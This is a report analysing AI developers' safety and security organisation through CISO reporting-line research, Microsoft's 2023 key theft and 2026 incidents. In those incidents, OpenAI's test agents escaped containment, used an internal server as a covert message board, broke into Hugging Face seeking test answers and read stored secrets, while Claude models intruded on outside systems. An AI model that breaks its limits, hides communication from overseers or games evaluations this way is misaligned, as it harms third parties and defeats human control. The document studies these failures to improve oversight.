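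Internal use is also a deployment. A developer's own staff often use a model before customers do, sometimes with access to source code and computing clusters that customers would not get. A developer that runs its main checks just before public release leaves this period uncovered. Anthropic now monitors most internal use of its frontier agents, confines the most autonomous ones or checks their actions with classifiers, and automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. OpenAI's separate safety review before employees use a model serves a similar purpose.

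Developers have sometimes allowed very little time for this testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Both accounts could be true, since automation speeds up measuring known dangers much more than searching for unknown ones.

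A short test can still justify caution, as OpenAI's few days of work on GPT-6 Astra did. It is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because testers may have run out of time before they found a problem.

### Anthropic's transfer of engineers

In 2026, Anthropic lent about 150 product engineers to security, and they also worked on reliability and privacy. Anthropic says the transfer was part of a company-wide effort that spring and was largely over before it disclosed the summer's incidents. The security team had started the effort because it judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic disclosed the transfer on 31 August, and ITPro presented it as a new measure after the incidents.

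If all 150 engineers stayed for two and a half months, they contributed about 31 person-years of work, slightly more than the 27 specialists in the BSIMM illustration would do in a year. This comparison is rough because the actual length of their stay is unknown.

This kind of transfer suits a backlog with a clear end. During the wider effort, Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity and retired old infrastructure. Product engineers may be better at some of this than security specialists, because they know which services will break without an old system. It also helped that teams had to meet strict exit criteria before leaving, rather than leaving after a fixed number of weeks.

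Some of these improvements need little further effort. A cluster that blocks outgoing traffic will keep doing so until someone changes the setting. Others create permanent work, such as Anthropic's expanded monitoring of the machines in its infrastructure, because somebody has to investigate the alerts after the borrowed engineers have gone. The product teams had also paused most new features, so the specialists could expect more review requests once that work resumed.

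Extra staff do little to address a risk that nobody has identified. Anthropic acknowledged that the spring effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. Another 150 engineers working on internal systems would probably not have discovered that an outside tester's environment was open to the internet. Someone needed to be responsible for those environments and check them before each test.

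By autumn Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees into safety and security work. New models may have created new demands, so the second transfer does not prove that the spring one failed. But a company that repeatedly borrows engineers for the same kind of work probably needs more permanent staff. It could also keep some of the benefit of these transfers by making returning engineers security champions in their old teams, with protected time for the role. They would bring recent, practical knowledge of the company's defences that a short training course could not easily provide.

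## What do mature cybersecurity organisations teach about reporting lines?

Companies have employed chief information security officers (CISOs) since the 1990s and still disagree about who should manage them. The usual candidates are the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the company's IT, the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the board. AI developers face a similar question about their heads of safety, with far less experience to draw on.

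### The dispute over the CISO's manager

For roughly the first ten years that the role existed, most CISOs reported to the CIO and had no duty to report to the board, according to the consultancy Protiviti (2021). The work was technical, and the CIO ran the systems that the CISO protected. A CISO inside the IT department also hears about new systems early and can get a flaw fixed without asking another executive for engineers.

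The objection to having a chief information security officer (CISO) report to the chief information officer (CIO) resembles the one to placing safety teams inside research. CIOs have to keep systems running, on time and within budget, so they may refuse a security repair that means taking a system offline. Andy Ellis of the investment firm YL Ventures told Fortune (2024) that this arrangement creates "unhealthy tension". A CISO tries to set security rules for all of a company's technology, while the CIO may run only its internal IT. Ellis would have the CISO report to the chief executive or, failing that, to the chief technology officer.

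Each alternative has drawbacks. A chief risk officer is independent of IT and used to weighing risks against costs, but may not understand a technical warning. The chief executive can overrule any other manager but has little time for details. Directors can hear bad news that managers would rather keep quiet, but they meet only a few times a year and cannot supervise the CISO's daily work. A CISO who "reports to the board" therefore usually has an ordinary manager as well as regular access to directors.

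TechTarget's *Why the ideal CISO reporting structure is highest level* says that CISOs most commonly report to the CIO, and that this arrangement is typically the least effective. The research firm IANS is less prescriptive in *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025). It finds no standard hierarchy and says that CISOs report to the chief executive mainly where a company considers information security critical to its success.

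The retailer Target revived the dispute in 2014, a year after hackers stole its customers' card data, when it hired a well-known security executive, Brad Maiorino, but had him report to the CIO. CSO Online's *Maybe it really does matter who the CISO reports to* (2014) reports that two security experts, Stephen Northcutt and Shawn Henry, thought the arrangement would make him less effective, while a third, John Pescatore, replied that there was "zero real-world correlation" between security and this reporting line.

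### Where CISOs report now

Most CISOs still report into IT. IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search surveyed 662 CISOs between April and November 2025 (IANS, *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever*). Of these, 64% reported into IT, typically to the CIO or chief technology officer, and 36% to the business side (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISO Role Reaches “Inflexion Point” With Executive-Level Titles*). Only 11% reported to the chief executive, and 5% each to the chief financial officer, the chief risk officer and the legal counsel (CSO Online, *It’s time to rethink CISO reporting lines*, 2026). Anthropic's CISO probably reports to the chief technology officer, which would be typical by this measure.

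CISOs' reporting lines vary with seniority. Among CISOs with executive titles at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 44% reported to a business leader outside IT, according to Hunt Scanlon's *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever*. The newsletter Material Incidents found a roughly similar pattern in US companies' annual reports, with nearly 40% of CISOs reporting to a CIO and another 31% to a chief executive, chief risk officer or chief technology officer.

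Survey questions about reporting lines are easy to misread. *The CISO Report* (2025), from the software company Splunk, originally stated that 82% of CISOs reported directly to the chief executive, but Splunk later changed "report" to "interact". A CISO may speak to the chief executive every week and still depend on the CIO for her budget and pay rise. Informal access can matter too, and the IANS survey found that a "dotted line", meaning a secondary reporting relationship, was often at least as important as the formal one.

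CISOs now routinely have access to directors. Georgia CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that 95% of CISOs regularly update their boards, but adds that many boards do little more than listen. In Splunk's survey, only 29% of CISOs had a director with cybersecurity expertise on their board, and 21% had been pressured not to report a compliance problem. A CISO can therefore brief the board regularly and still have a manager who wants a problem left out.

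### Does the reporting line affect breaches?

The best-known figures come from a 2014 survey of more than 9,000 people by the accountancy firm PwC and two trade magazines. Organisations whose CISO reported to the CIO had 14% more downtime from security incidents, and 46% higher financial losses, than those whose CISO reported to the chief executive. The previous year's survey found differences in the same direction.

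Forrester's *Five Reasons Why CISOs Should Report To CEOs* makes a similar case. Among security decision-makers at companies where the CISO reported to the chief executive or board, 19% estimated that their company had been breached three to five times. The figure was 29% where the CISO reported into IT and 27% where the CISO reported to another executive, such as the chief risk officer. These figures are based on respondents' own estimates and don't show how many reported fewer than three breaches or more than five.

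Neither survey can separate the effect of the reporting line from other differences between companies. For example, a survey might cover 100 companies that are careful about security and 100 that are careless. Suppose intruders breach 10% of the careful companies and 30% of the careless ones in a given year, and the reporting line has no effect. If the CISO reports to the chief executive at 80 of the careful companies but only 20 of the careless ones, the breach rate would be 14% among companies with that reporting line and 26% among the rest.

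| CISO reports to | Careful companies | Careless companies | Breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 80 | 20 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 14% |
| CIO | 20 | 80 | 2 + 24 = 26 | 26% |

A survey of these companies would suggest that moving the CISO nearly halves the risk of a breach, even though the move itself would have no effect. Real companies do differ in this way. Gao (2023), in *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, found that large listed US companies were more likely to put a CISO in the top management team when competitors had done so or had suffered breaches. Forrester argues that its figures rule out a recent major breach as the reason for moving the CISO, but a company may also make the move after a breach elsewhere, or because it already takes security seriously.

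Breach counts are also ambiguous, because better security staff find more breaches. Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of a good relationship between the internal audit and information security functions*, found that a CISO independent of IT tended to have a better relationship with internal audit. Where that relationship was better, companies detected more security incidents, both before and after they had caused material harm. These companies might look worse on Forrester's measure than companies that detected none.

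Other research suggests that the seniority of technology executives also matters, in addition to the CISO's independence from them. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* finds fewer breaches from 2005 to 2017 at companies with a CIO in the top management team. This is evidence against treating the CIO mainly as an obstacle to security, though it doesn't show where the CISO should report.

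Gao also compared CISOs who reported inside and outside IT. Companies with greater security awareness tended to have lower operating income, but this relationship was weaker where the CISO reported outside IT. This is some evidence that independence from IT makes security work less costly to the business, but it is not evidence about breaches.

A better study would follow companies that had to change who their CISO reports to, for reasons unrelated to their own security, and compare them with similar companies that did not. Varghese and Bui (2026), in *From Oversight to Resilience*, have begun to extract reporting lines from US companies' annual filings and link them to what happened after breaches. They describe the existing evidence as limited and have not yet published results. Independence from IT probably helps somewhat, since the mechanism is plausible and several weak findings agree,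 but figures such as 46% are not reliable estimates of how much.

### A rule that guarantees access to the board

Since 2017, New York's financial regulator has required the banks, insurers and other firms it supervises to have a CISO. Under the regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, the CISO must report in writing to the board or an equivalent body at least once a year on the firm's security programme and material risks. Amendments adopted in 2023 also require the CISO to raise material problems promptly and directors to understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it.

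The regulation lets each firm choose the CISO's manager, so a firm whose CISO reports to the CIO can comply. The CIO could press the CISO to soften the annual report, but she has a personal reason to resist, because she and the firm's most senior executive must both sign a yearly statement on whether the firm has complied.

A legislature could write a similar rule for AI developers without deciding whether safety teams belong inside research. California's SB 53 already sends employees' anonymous reports to directors, but only when someone decides to complain. A compulsory report from the head of safety would reach directors regardless, and leaving out a known problem would be a breach of duty. Annual reports would be too infrequent for a company that releases several models a year, so the law might require one before each major launch.

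### Microsoft's stolen key

Microsoft's experience is useful because government investigators examined its decisions in detail after a serious intrusion. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a body of US officials and private-sector experts that investigated major cyber incidents, drew on interviews with 20 organisations for its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a small piece of data signed with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone with the key can forge tokens and skip the login. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a group that investigators associate with the Chinese government, used a stolen key to read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to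 China. The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Replacing keys regularly limits the damage if someone steals one. Microsoft did this by hand for its consumer system, but stopped in 2021 after a large cloud outage. It had not finished building an automatic replacement system, and nothing alerted staff that a key was too old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a separate flaw, business and government mailboxes also accepted its signatures.

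The State Department discovered the intrusion with an alert it had written itself, which relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. By the time the Board reported, Microsoft's investigators had tested 46 hypotheses about the theft but still did not know how or when the intruders had obtained the key. Microsoft published a probable explanation in September 2023 and soon found that it had no evidence for an essential part of it, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. It told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed because customers needed to know whether the route the intruders had used was still open.

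The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate". It based this partly on controls that other large cloud companies had and Microsoft lacked. It recommended that the chief executive and directors deal with security culture themselves, publish a plan with deadlines, and hold senior officers accountable for it. It also suggested that Microsoft consider giving new cloud features lower priority until security had improved substantially.

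Charlie Bell, Microsoft's head of security, had reported directly to the chief executive since 2021, so the key stayed valid for well over a year while security was represented among the company's top executives. The decision to stop replacing keys shows why seniority was not enough. Customers notice an outage within minutes, but an old key does no visible harm until someone steals it. An executive who hears about both will tend to deal with the outage first, whoever the CISO reports to. Seniority also doesn't help when an alert is missing, because the security executive doesn't know there is a problem to raise.

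### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it in 2024, after the Board's report. As part of this response, it brought its new deputy CISOs together in a Cybersecurity Governance Council. By late 2025 it had added deputies for subjects such as European regulation and internal operations, according to the November edition of its *Securing our future* (2025).

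A deputy CISO knows one division's systems well and can share information with the other deputies on the council. If this arrangement had existed in 2021, the deputy for identity systems could have entered the ageing key in a company-wide list of risks, with an owner and a date for replacing it. The council would then have seen that the key was overdue for replacement. Deputies can still come under pressure from the divisions they work with, so their independence depends heavily on whether the CISO or the division's head decides their pay and promotion.

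Microsoft also promised in May 2024 to tie part of its senior leaders' pay to progress on its security plans. Other employees have a security priority that counts in their performance reviews, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative*. Such incentives directly affect the executives who would otherwise put features first, which changing the CISO's reporting line would not do.

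Security bonuses can also have side effects. Gao found that companies disclosed breaches to the US financial regulator sooner when they paid their technology executives more, but later when they paid their other executives more. Directors' experience of cybersecurity did not speed up disclosure. These findings concern the level of pay, not bonuses for security, but they are a reason to check what a pay scheme does in practice. Executives who help choose the milestones for their bonuses may prefer easy ones.

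The April edition of Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the company's security effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or about 31,000 person-years. That is roughly a thousand times the estimated effort from Anthropic's loan of 150 engineers, though Microsoft is a much larger company with decades of old systems to repair. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects Microsoft's claim that this was the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history. Microsoft halted development of its core software during a security campaign 22 years earlier, but did not do so this time.

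### What outsiders can confirm

The latest figures in Microsoft's *Securing our future* (July 2026) are mostly good. The company says phishing-resistant login methods now protect 99.97% of its user-device combinations. It has removed public access from more than 732,000 resources and shut down 1.4 million unused applications. More than 99% of full-time employees have completed compulsory training. Microsoft credits the deputy CISOs and a central risk register with making people accountable for this work.

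The accompanying *July 2026 SFI progress report* from Microsoft (2026) gives a more modest account of progress. More than two and a half years after the initiative's launch, only three of its objectives have reached their target, while three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress.

High percentages can be less reassuring than they look. If Microsoft had a million combinations of users and devices, 99.97% coverage would leave 300 unprotected, and an intruder may need only one. Microsoft also says in its report that the worst failures come from small gaps that attackers chain together. Completed training is even weaker evidence, because employees who took a course might still not report an ageing key.

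Outsiders can check some of this. Customers can see new security settings in Microsoft's products, and the deputy CISOs have public roles. But the figures for internal systems are Microsoft's own, and the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members the US government dismissed in January 2025, has not returned to examine them. Attacks in July 2025 on SharePoint, document-sharing software that some customers run on their own servers, showed that serious flaws remained in Microsoft's products, but they are weak evidence of whether its own cloud is now safer.

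There is no way to tell how much of any improvement came from the new structure, because Microsoft added deputy CISOs, changed pay, trained staff and assigned thousands of engineers to security over the same period. An AI developer that copied only the deputy CISOs would have little reason to expect the same results.

### What carries over to AI developers

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND studied how US rules enforce security across whole industries, including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and card payments. They also interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They found that successful regimes depend on four elements: an overseer with authority, money and expertise; clear requirements; a way to verify compliance; and penalties or lost benefits for those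 who don't comply. Regimes where any of these was weak had less compliance and more security gaps.

RAND was writing about regulation, but its four elements are also useful for testing a company's internal arrangements. Microsoft had a requirement, because it planned to retire the key in 2021. It lacked verification, because nothing warned staff when the date passed, and the Board's call to hold senior officers accountable suggests that consequences were weak too. A better reporting line would mainly have strengthened the overseer's authority.

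OpenAI's unmet promise of computing power to its Superalignment team had the same weaknesses. The requirement was clear, but apparently nobody checked whether it was met or faced consequences when it wasn't. Having the team's leaders report to someone more senior might have helped, but sending the board a quarterly figure for the computing power the team received would have addressed the problem more directly.

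RAND also recommends that requirements be proportionate to the risk a company poses and its capacity to meet them. A start-up with 40 employees may reasonably put one person in charge of both safety and security, provided that person has access to the directors. This arrangement is harder to justify at a company that trains frontier models.

Separation of duties, an ordinary security principle, applies to safety almost unchanged. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this practice, which divides a task so that no single person or team can carry out an operation with broad effects. A company that doesn't let engineers approve their own changes to its login system can also prevent the people who train a model from being the ones who declare it safe. The two groups can belong to the same department, provided that the person who trains the model cannot overrule the person who approves it.

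Political compromise shaped many features of the older regimes, so RAND's researchers do not present them as best practice. They say strict government standards would give the most security and the highest compliance, but would burden companies most and might favour the richest ones. Voluntary certification would be cheaper, but its standards would probably be weaker because companies could decline to join.

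### Where the comparison breaks down

Security staff often know who their attackers are. Researchers had tracked Storm-0558 for over 20 years and linked it to attacks on Google and others in 2009 and on the security company RSA in 2011. The Board could therefore criticise Microsoft for not redesigning its systems after the same group had repeatedly tried to steal keys. By contrast, an AI safety team may be worried about a tendency that first appeared in last month's model and may be gone, or better hidden, in the next.

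Security also has a shared public catalogue of known software flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Since 1999 it has given flaws their own numbers, so two companies can quickly check whether they have both fixed the same one. Findings about a model's behaviour are much harder to transfer from one developer to another. If one developer's model deceives its users in certain tests, another developer cannot look up whether its own model has the same fault, because the two models learned from different data and may respond differently to identical tests.

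The deepest difference between cybersecurity and AI safety is that AI safety has no agreed test of failure. Nobody disputed that intruders had read the State Department's email, only why it had happened. But if a model gives novices useful advice about growing a pathogen, one expert may consider it too dangerous to release, while another thinks that novices would still fail in the laboratory. No disaster has occurred to show who is right, and the safety team exists to prevent one. RAND noted in 2025 that there was little precedent for serious harm to society from security lapses at AI companies. The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 provided some real cases, but these help little in judging the danger from biology.

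A head of safety will therefore often have to argue from forecasts where a CISO could point to an incident, and colleagues can dismiss forecasts more easily. This strengthens the case for giving her direct access to the board and a say in launches that does not depend on winning every technical argument. It also makes it harder to judge whether she is using a veto well. If she blocks a model that would have been harmless, the company may never find out, whereas a CISO's warnings can sometimes be checked against the attacks that follow.

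AI developers also lack shared norms. The Board could compare Microsoft with other cloud companies because they faced the same attackers and used comparable controls. RAND found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on different standards even for conventional security, and that developers used different thresholds for deciding when a model needs more protection. An investigator judging whether a developer's safety team had met the industry's normal standard would first have to work out what that standard was.

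AI developers are better placed to investigate incidents. Microsoft had no logs from which to reconstruct the theft of its key, but a developer that keeps its model checkpoints and test records can rerun a troubling episode, thousands of times if necessary, changing one condition at a time. If companies keep these records and let others see them, the industry could learn a good deal from near misses before anyone suffers serious harm.

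## What did the incidents of 2026 reveal about how teams were organised?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. For weeks beforehand, agents had been exchanging messages on one of OpenAI's internal servers, which the company had not intended, and some staff had noticed. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, gives enough dates to trace what happened to each warning inside the company.

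### How the warnings travelled at OpenAI

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal server | Nobody, as far as is known | More agents join in |
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An unnamed internal team | The leaders of incident response apparently don't learn what it means |
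| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious scanning | On-call responders | They trace it to a cyber evaluation and let the run continue |
| 4 to 7 July | Agents' activity crashes the server | Security responders | They repair the server, and evaluations resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | It discloses the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible |
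| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual use of internal accounts | Security responders | They begin stopping the evaluation that day |
| 20 and 21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI informs Hugging Face, then the public |

OpenAI has not named a risk owner for any of these points. The team that saw the activity in late May may have regarded it as a curiosity, since the first message only asked other agents for a missing file. Different groups probably looked after the training run, the server and the network, so no single group would clearly have been responsible for dealing with agents that misused all three. A closer look could have revealed that on 26 May agents in a separate research task were already using other people's accounts on Hugging Face, although OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July breach.

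The responders on 27 June worked out that agents in the evaluation were using the server both as a message board and as a way to move through the network, but they advised against stopping the run. OpenAI hasn't explained why. One plausible reason is that the evaluation asked agents to hack software, so an alarm about hacking could look like a sign that the test was working. To tell whether the hacking was part of the test, the responders needed to know which systems the agents were allowed to attack, and it is unclear whether they asked the people running the evaluation.

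When the server crashed a week later, the leaders of OpenAI's incident response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Their own on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen it in May, but the information had not reached the leaders, who were deciding what to do next.

Those leaders oversaw a competent response to an ordinary server intrusion. Their staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. Rebuilding the server also happened to erase the messages. But the main model behind the later attack had been in training while the message board existed. On 8 July, a day after evaluations resumed, its agents created a new board. A security specialist could confirm that the server was clean, but alignment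 researchers also needed to ask whether training had taught the model to look for such channels. It is not known whether any of them took part in the decision to restart.

After the breach, OpenAI had another opportunity to realise that its agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent". OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Some OpenAI staff already knew that the company's agents had taken over an internal server during a hacking test, but apparently nobody connected this to the breach.

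The alarm on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, which the agents had begun attacking again. Responders began shutting down the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alarm, and in the meantime the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion into its own systems. OpenAI's security tools were evidently better at detecting harm to OpenAI than harm its agents did to others.

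Information moved much faster once OpenAI understood the scale of the problem. Teams from across the company reported regularly to executives, and OpenAI (2026) announced that the board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review.

In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Sabin (2026) concluded that OpenAI had both missed warning signs and failed to act on them, which are different problems. On 27 June, staff saw the activity and let it continue, so they needed a clearer rule about when to stop. In early July, leaders lacked information that their colleagues had, so they needed a shared record of earlier alerts. A new reporting line for the head of safety would not have provided either.

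### The gap between products and research

The July evaluations had none of the protections that apply when customers use OpenAI's models. For customers, classifiers block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions tell the model to stay within its task, and in some products a second model reviews risky actions before they happen.

There was a good reason to leave out the classifiers, which would have prevented OpenAI from measuring how well the model could hack. The lack of monitoring is harder to justify, because monitoring can alert staff without affecting the score. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one model reads the reasoning that another writes out as it works. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that this monitoring covered many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations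 in the incident.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it probably overstates the monitors' performance a little, because researchers had improved their monitoring methods on this kind of behaviour after learning what to look for. A page would also have helped only if the responders had stopped the run, which they had declined to do in June.

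The gap may have come from organising safeguards around launches. A product team has to show that its safeguards work before customers get a model. OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype mainly responsible for the attack, so the prototype didn't face that check. Only a few employees used it, which may have made it seem less risky than a product with millions of users. Yet OpenAI was running a highly capable model with reduced safeguards on tasks that rewarded hacking. Whoever approves removing a safeguard for a test should also have to name what will replace it and who will watch the run.

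### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI decided to centralise its incident response after concluding that misbehaviour by agents did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. It is adding a procedure for misaligned models to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure will define which behaviours staff must escalate, how urgently, and which teams must respond. It will also set out who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders who may be affected and approve a restart.

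The last of these powers is easy to overlook. In July, restarting the evaluations did more damage than the delay in stopping them, because the attack on Hugging Face came from evaluations that resumed after the outage. If an alignment researcher had needed to approve the restart along with the security team, someone would at least have had a reason to read the agents' messages first.

OpenAI now has people on call around the clock to respond to its most severe alerts. Under its rule, these alerts lead to a pause unless responders can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company aims to notify responders within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, and is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page.

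Under the new 30-minute rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have been expected to pause the run if the alert counted as severe. They had found real, unintended activity, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false merely because the activity seemed harmless. On 19 July, the same timetable would have required a pause by about 13:03 UTC, 100 minutes before the agents began reading the stored secrets. But both alerts came from an ordinary security tool, and OpenAI announced the rule for its chain-of-thought monitors. To close the gap, the rule would need to cover alerts from both sources.

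The people who set the severity levels will therefore have considerable power. Every false alarm that stops a large run wastes computing time and annoys researchers, who may press for a higher threshold. If the research managers whose runs are stopped can raise it by themselves, the rule may gradually become less effective without anyone formally abandoning it. OpenAI has not disclosed who sets the threshold.

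OpenAI detected the September breach quickly, which is some evidence that its monitoring has improved, but one case is not enough to establish how reliable it is.

### Anthropic's unread records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found the three intrusions by Claude models, all during exercises built by Irregular, the outside tester whose environment was misconfigured. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access, and neither company knew.

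Anthropic acted quickly once it began its review on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and found the three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

However, the records had been available for months. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected from April until late July. It added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have found the intrusions. Anthropic's routine reviews mostly covered only a sample of records, so they could easily miss an incident outside that sample.

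Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which meant the delay was even longer than it had first appeared. Staff found the relevant records in August while preparing material for METR's independent investigation. The prospect of that outside review apparently helped the company find an incident that its own urgent first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

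Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had different organisational problems. OpenAI's staff saw warnings that did not reach the right people or did not lead them to act. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic saw a warning before July, so a better escalation procedure would have done little there. Anthropic needed to check the environments beforehand and have someone read the records soon after each test.

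In August Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. When the environment was misconfigured, nothing else stopped the models. The prompts did not clearly specify which systems were off limits, nobody checked that the environment was sealed, and no monitor could intervene during the test.

### Who owns a risk that runs through a contractor?

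Anthropic wrote that its internal security had not contributed to the three incidents, because they took place in another company's environment. In the same post, it called them a failure of operational security. The two statements are compatible only if "internal security" excludes the contractor's systems. That boundary may help explain the failure. Anthropic's security staff had spent the spring strengthening the company's own infrastructure, with help from borrowed product engineers, while the models were also running on systems those staff did not control.

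Irregular was in the best position to check the network settings. Anthropic knew more about what its models could do, and it had supplied them without their usual safeguards. Each company might reasonably have assumed that the other had confirmed the environment was sealed. Schuett thought gaps in risk management could arise this way. The exact misunderstanding is not public.

The developer should own the overall risk, even if a contractor carries out most of the checks, because the developer decides to run the test, benefits from the results and can refuse to supply the model. Anthropic seems to have moved towards this view, since it said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", though this did not mean that Irregular had no responsibility.

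Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Testers should:

- isolate the environment and verify this before each evaluation
- have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the main test
- confirm that the exercise has a solution
- tell the model what it may and may not do
- monitor the run and end it if the model goes outside its limits.

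These precautions are sensible, but most of them are the tester's responsibility. Anthropic has promised more rigorous checks of its vendors but has not named a person or team who must approve each environment. Suppose an Anthropic manager orders a week of tests from a contractor. The contractor could send evidence that the machines cannot reach the internet, Anthropic's security staff could repeat the check, and the manager, as the risk owner, could then sign the approval. The approval would lapse if the contractor changed the network during the week. Under this arrangement, nobody could later say that they thought the other company had checked.

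This much control need not compromise the tester's independence, as long as the developer controls how the model is contained and leaves the tester free to decide what to test and to report the findings.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the tester is a public body. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic could set conditions for supplying a model, but it would have less power to supervise a government's tests than tests run by a company it pays. The two sides would need to agree in advance who monitors the test and who can stop it.

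### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests, and "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped.

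Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

In a statement published in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The company said it took misalignment seriously and had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it since the incident. It denied being uncooperative, saying it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

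OpenAI's account supports part of the state's case, because the company admits that it should have responded more quickly to early signals. The evidence for the claim about culture is weaker. The timeline is consistent with managers putting speed first, but also with responders misunderstanding an unfamiliar kind of incident. If employees were discouraged from raising concerns, that could help explain why the sighting in May went no further, but the state would have to prove that they were discouraged. OpenAI's point about other developers is fair, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed intrusions by their models, but it does not explain what happened to the warnings in May and June.

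The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The figure can be compared with other developers' records only if they use the same definition of losing control.

California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be only $400,000, but it might count them differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

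### What no organisation chart would have prevented

Better escalation would probably have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, because either the June alert or the server crash could have led OpenAI to keep the evaluations switched off. But better escalation would not have changed the model's tendencies. OpenAI found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more during training and had sometimes earned rewards for it. Alignment researchers have to correct that through training, whoever they report to.

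The agents also exploited software flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about, even though the company had tested the environment beforehand. Moving the security team to another part of the company would not have revealed the flaws, but that doesn't settle whether a dedicated red team would have found them.

Some causes that seemed technical were also partly organisational. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and the people who created the evaluation had warned that some might be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An employee responsible for the evaluation's quality could have removed them or told the agents that they were allowed to give up. The agents would then have had fewer reasons to cheat, although the model would still have had a habit of cheating.

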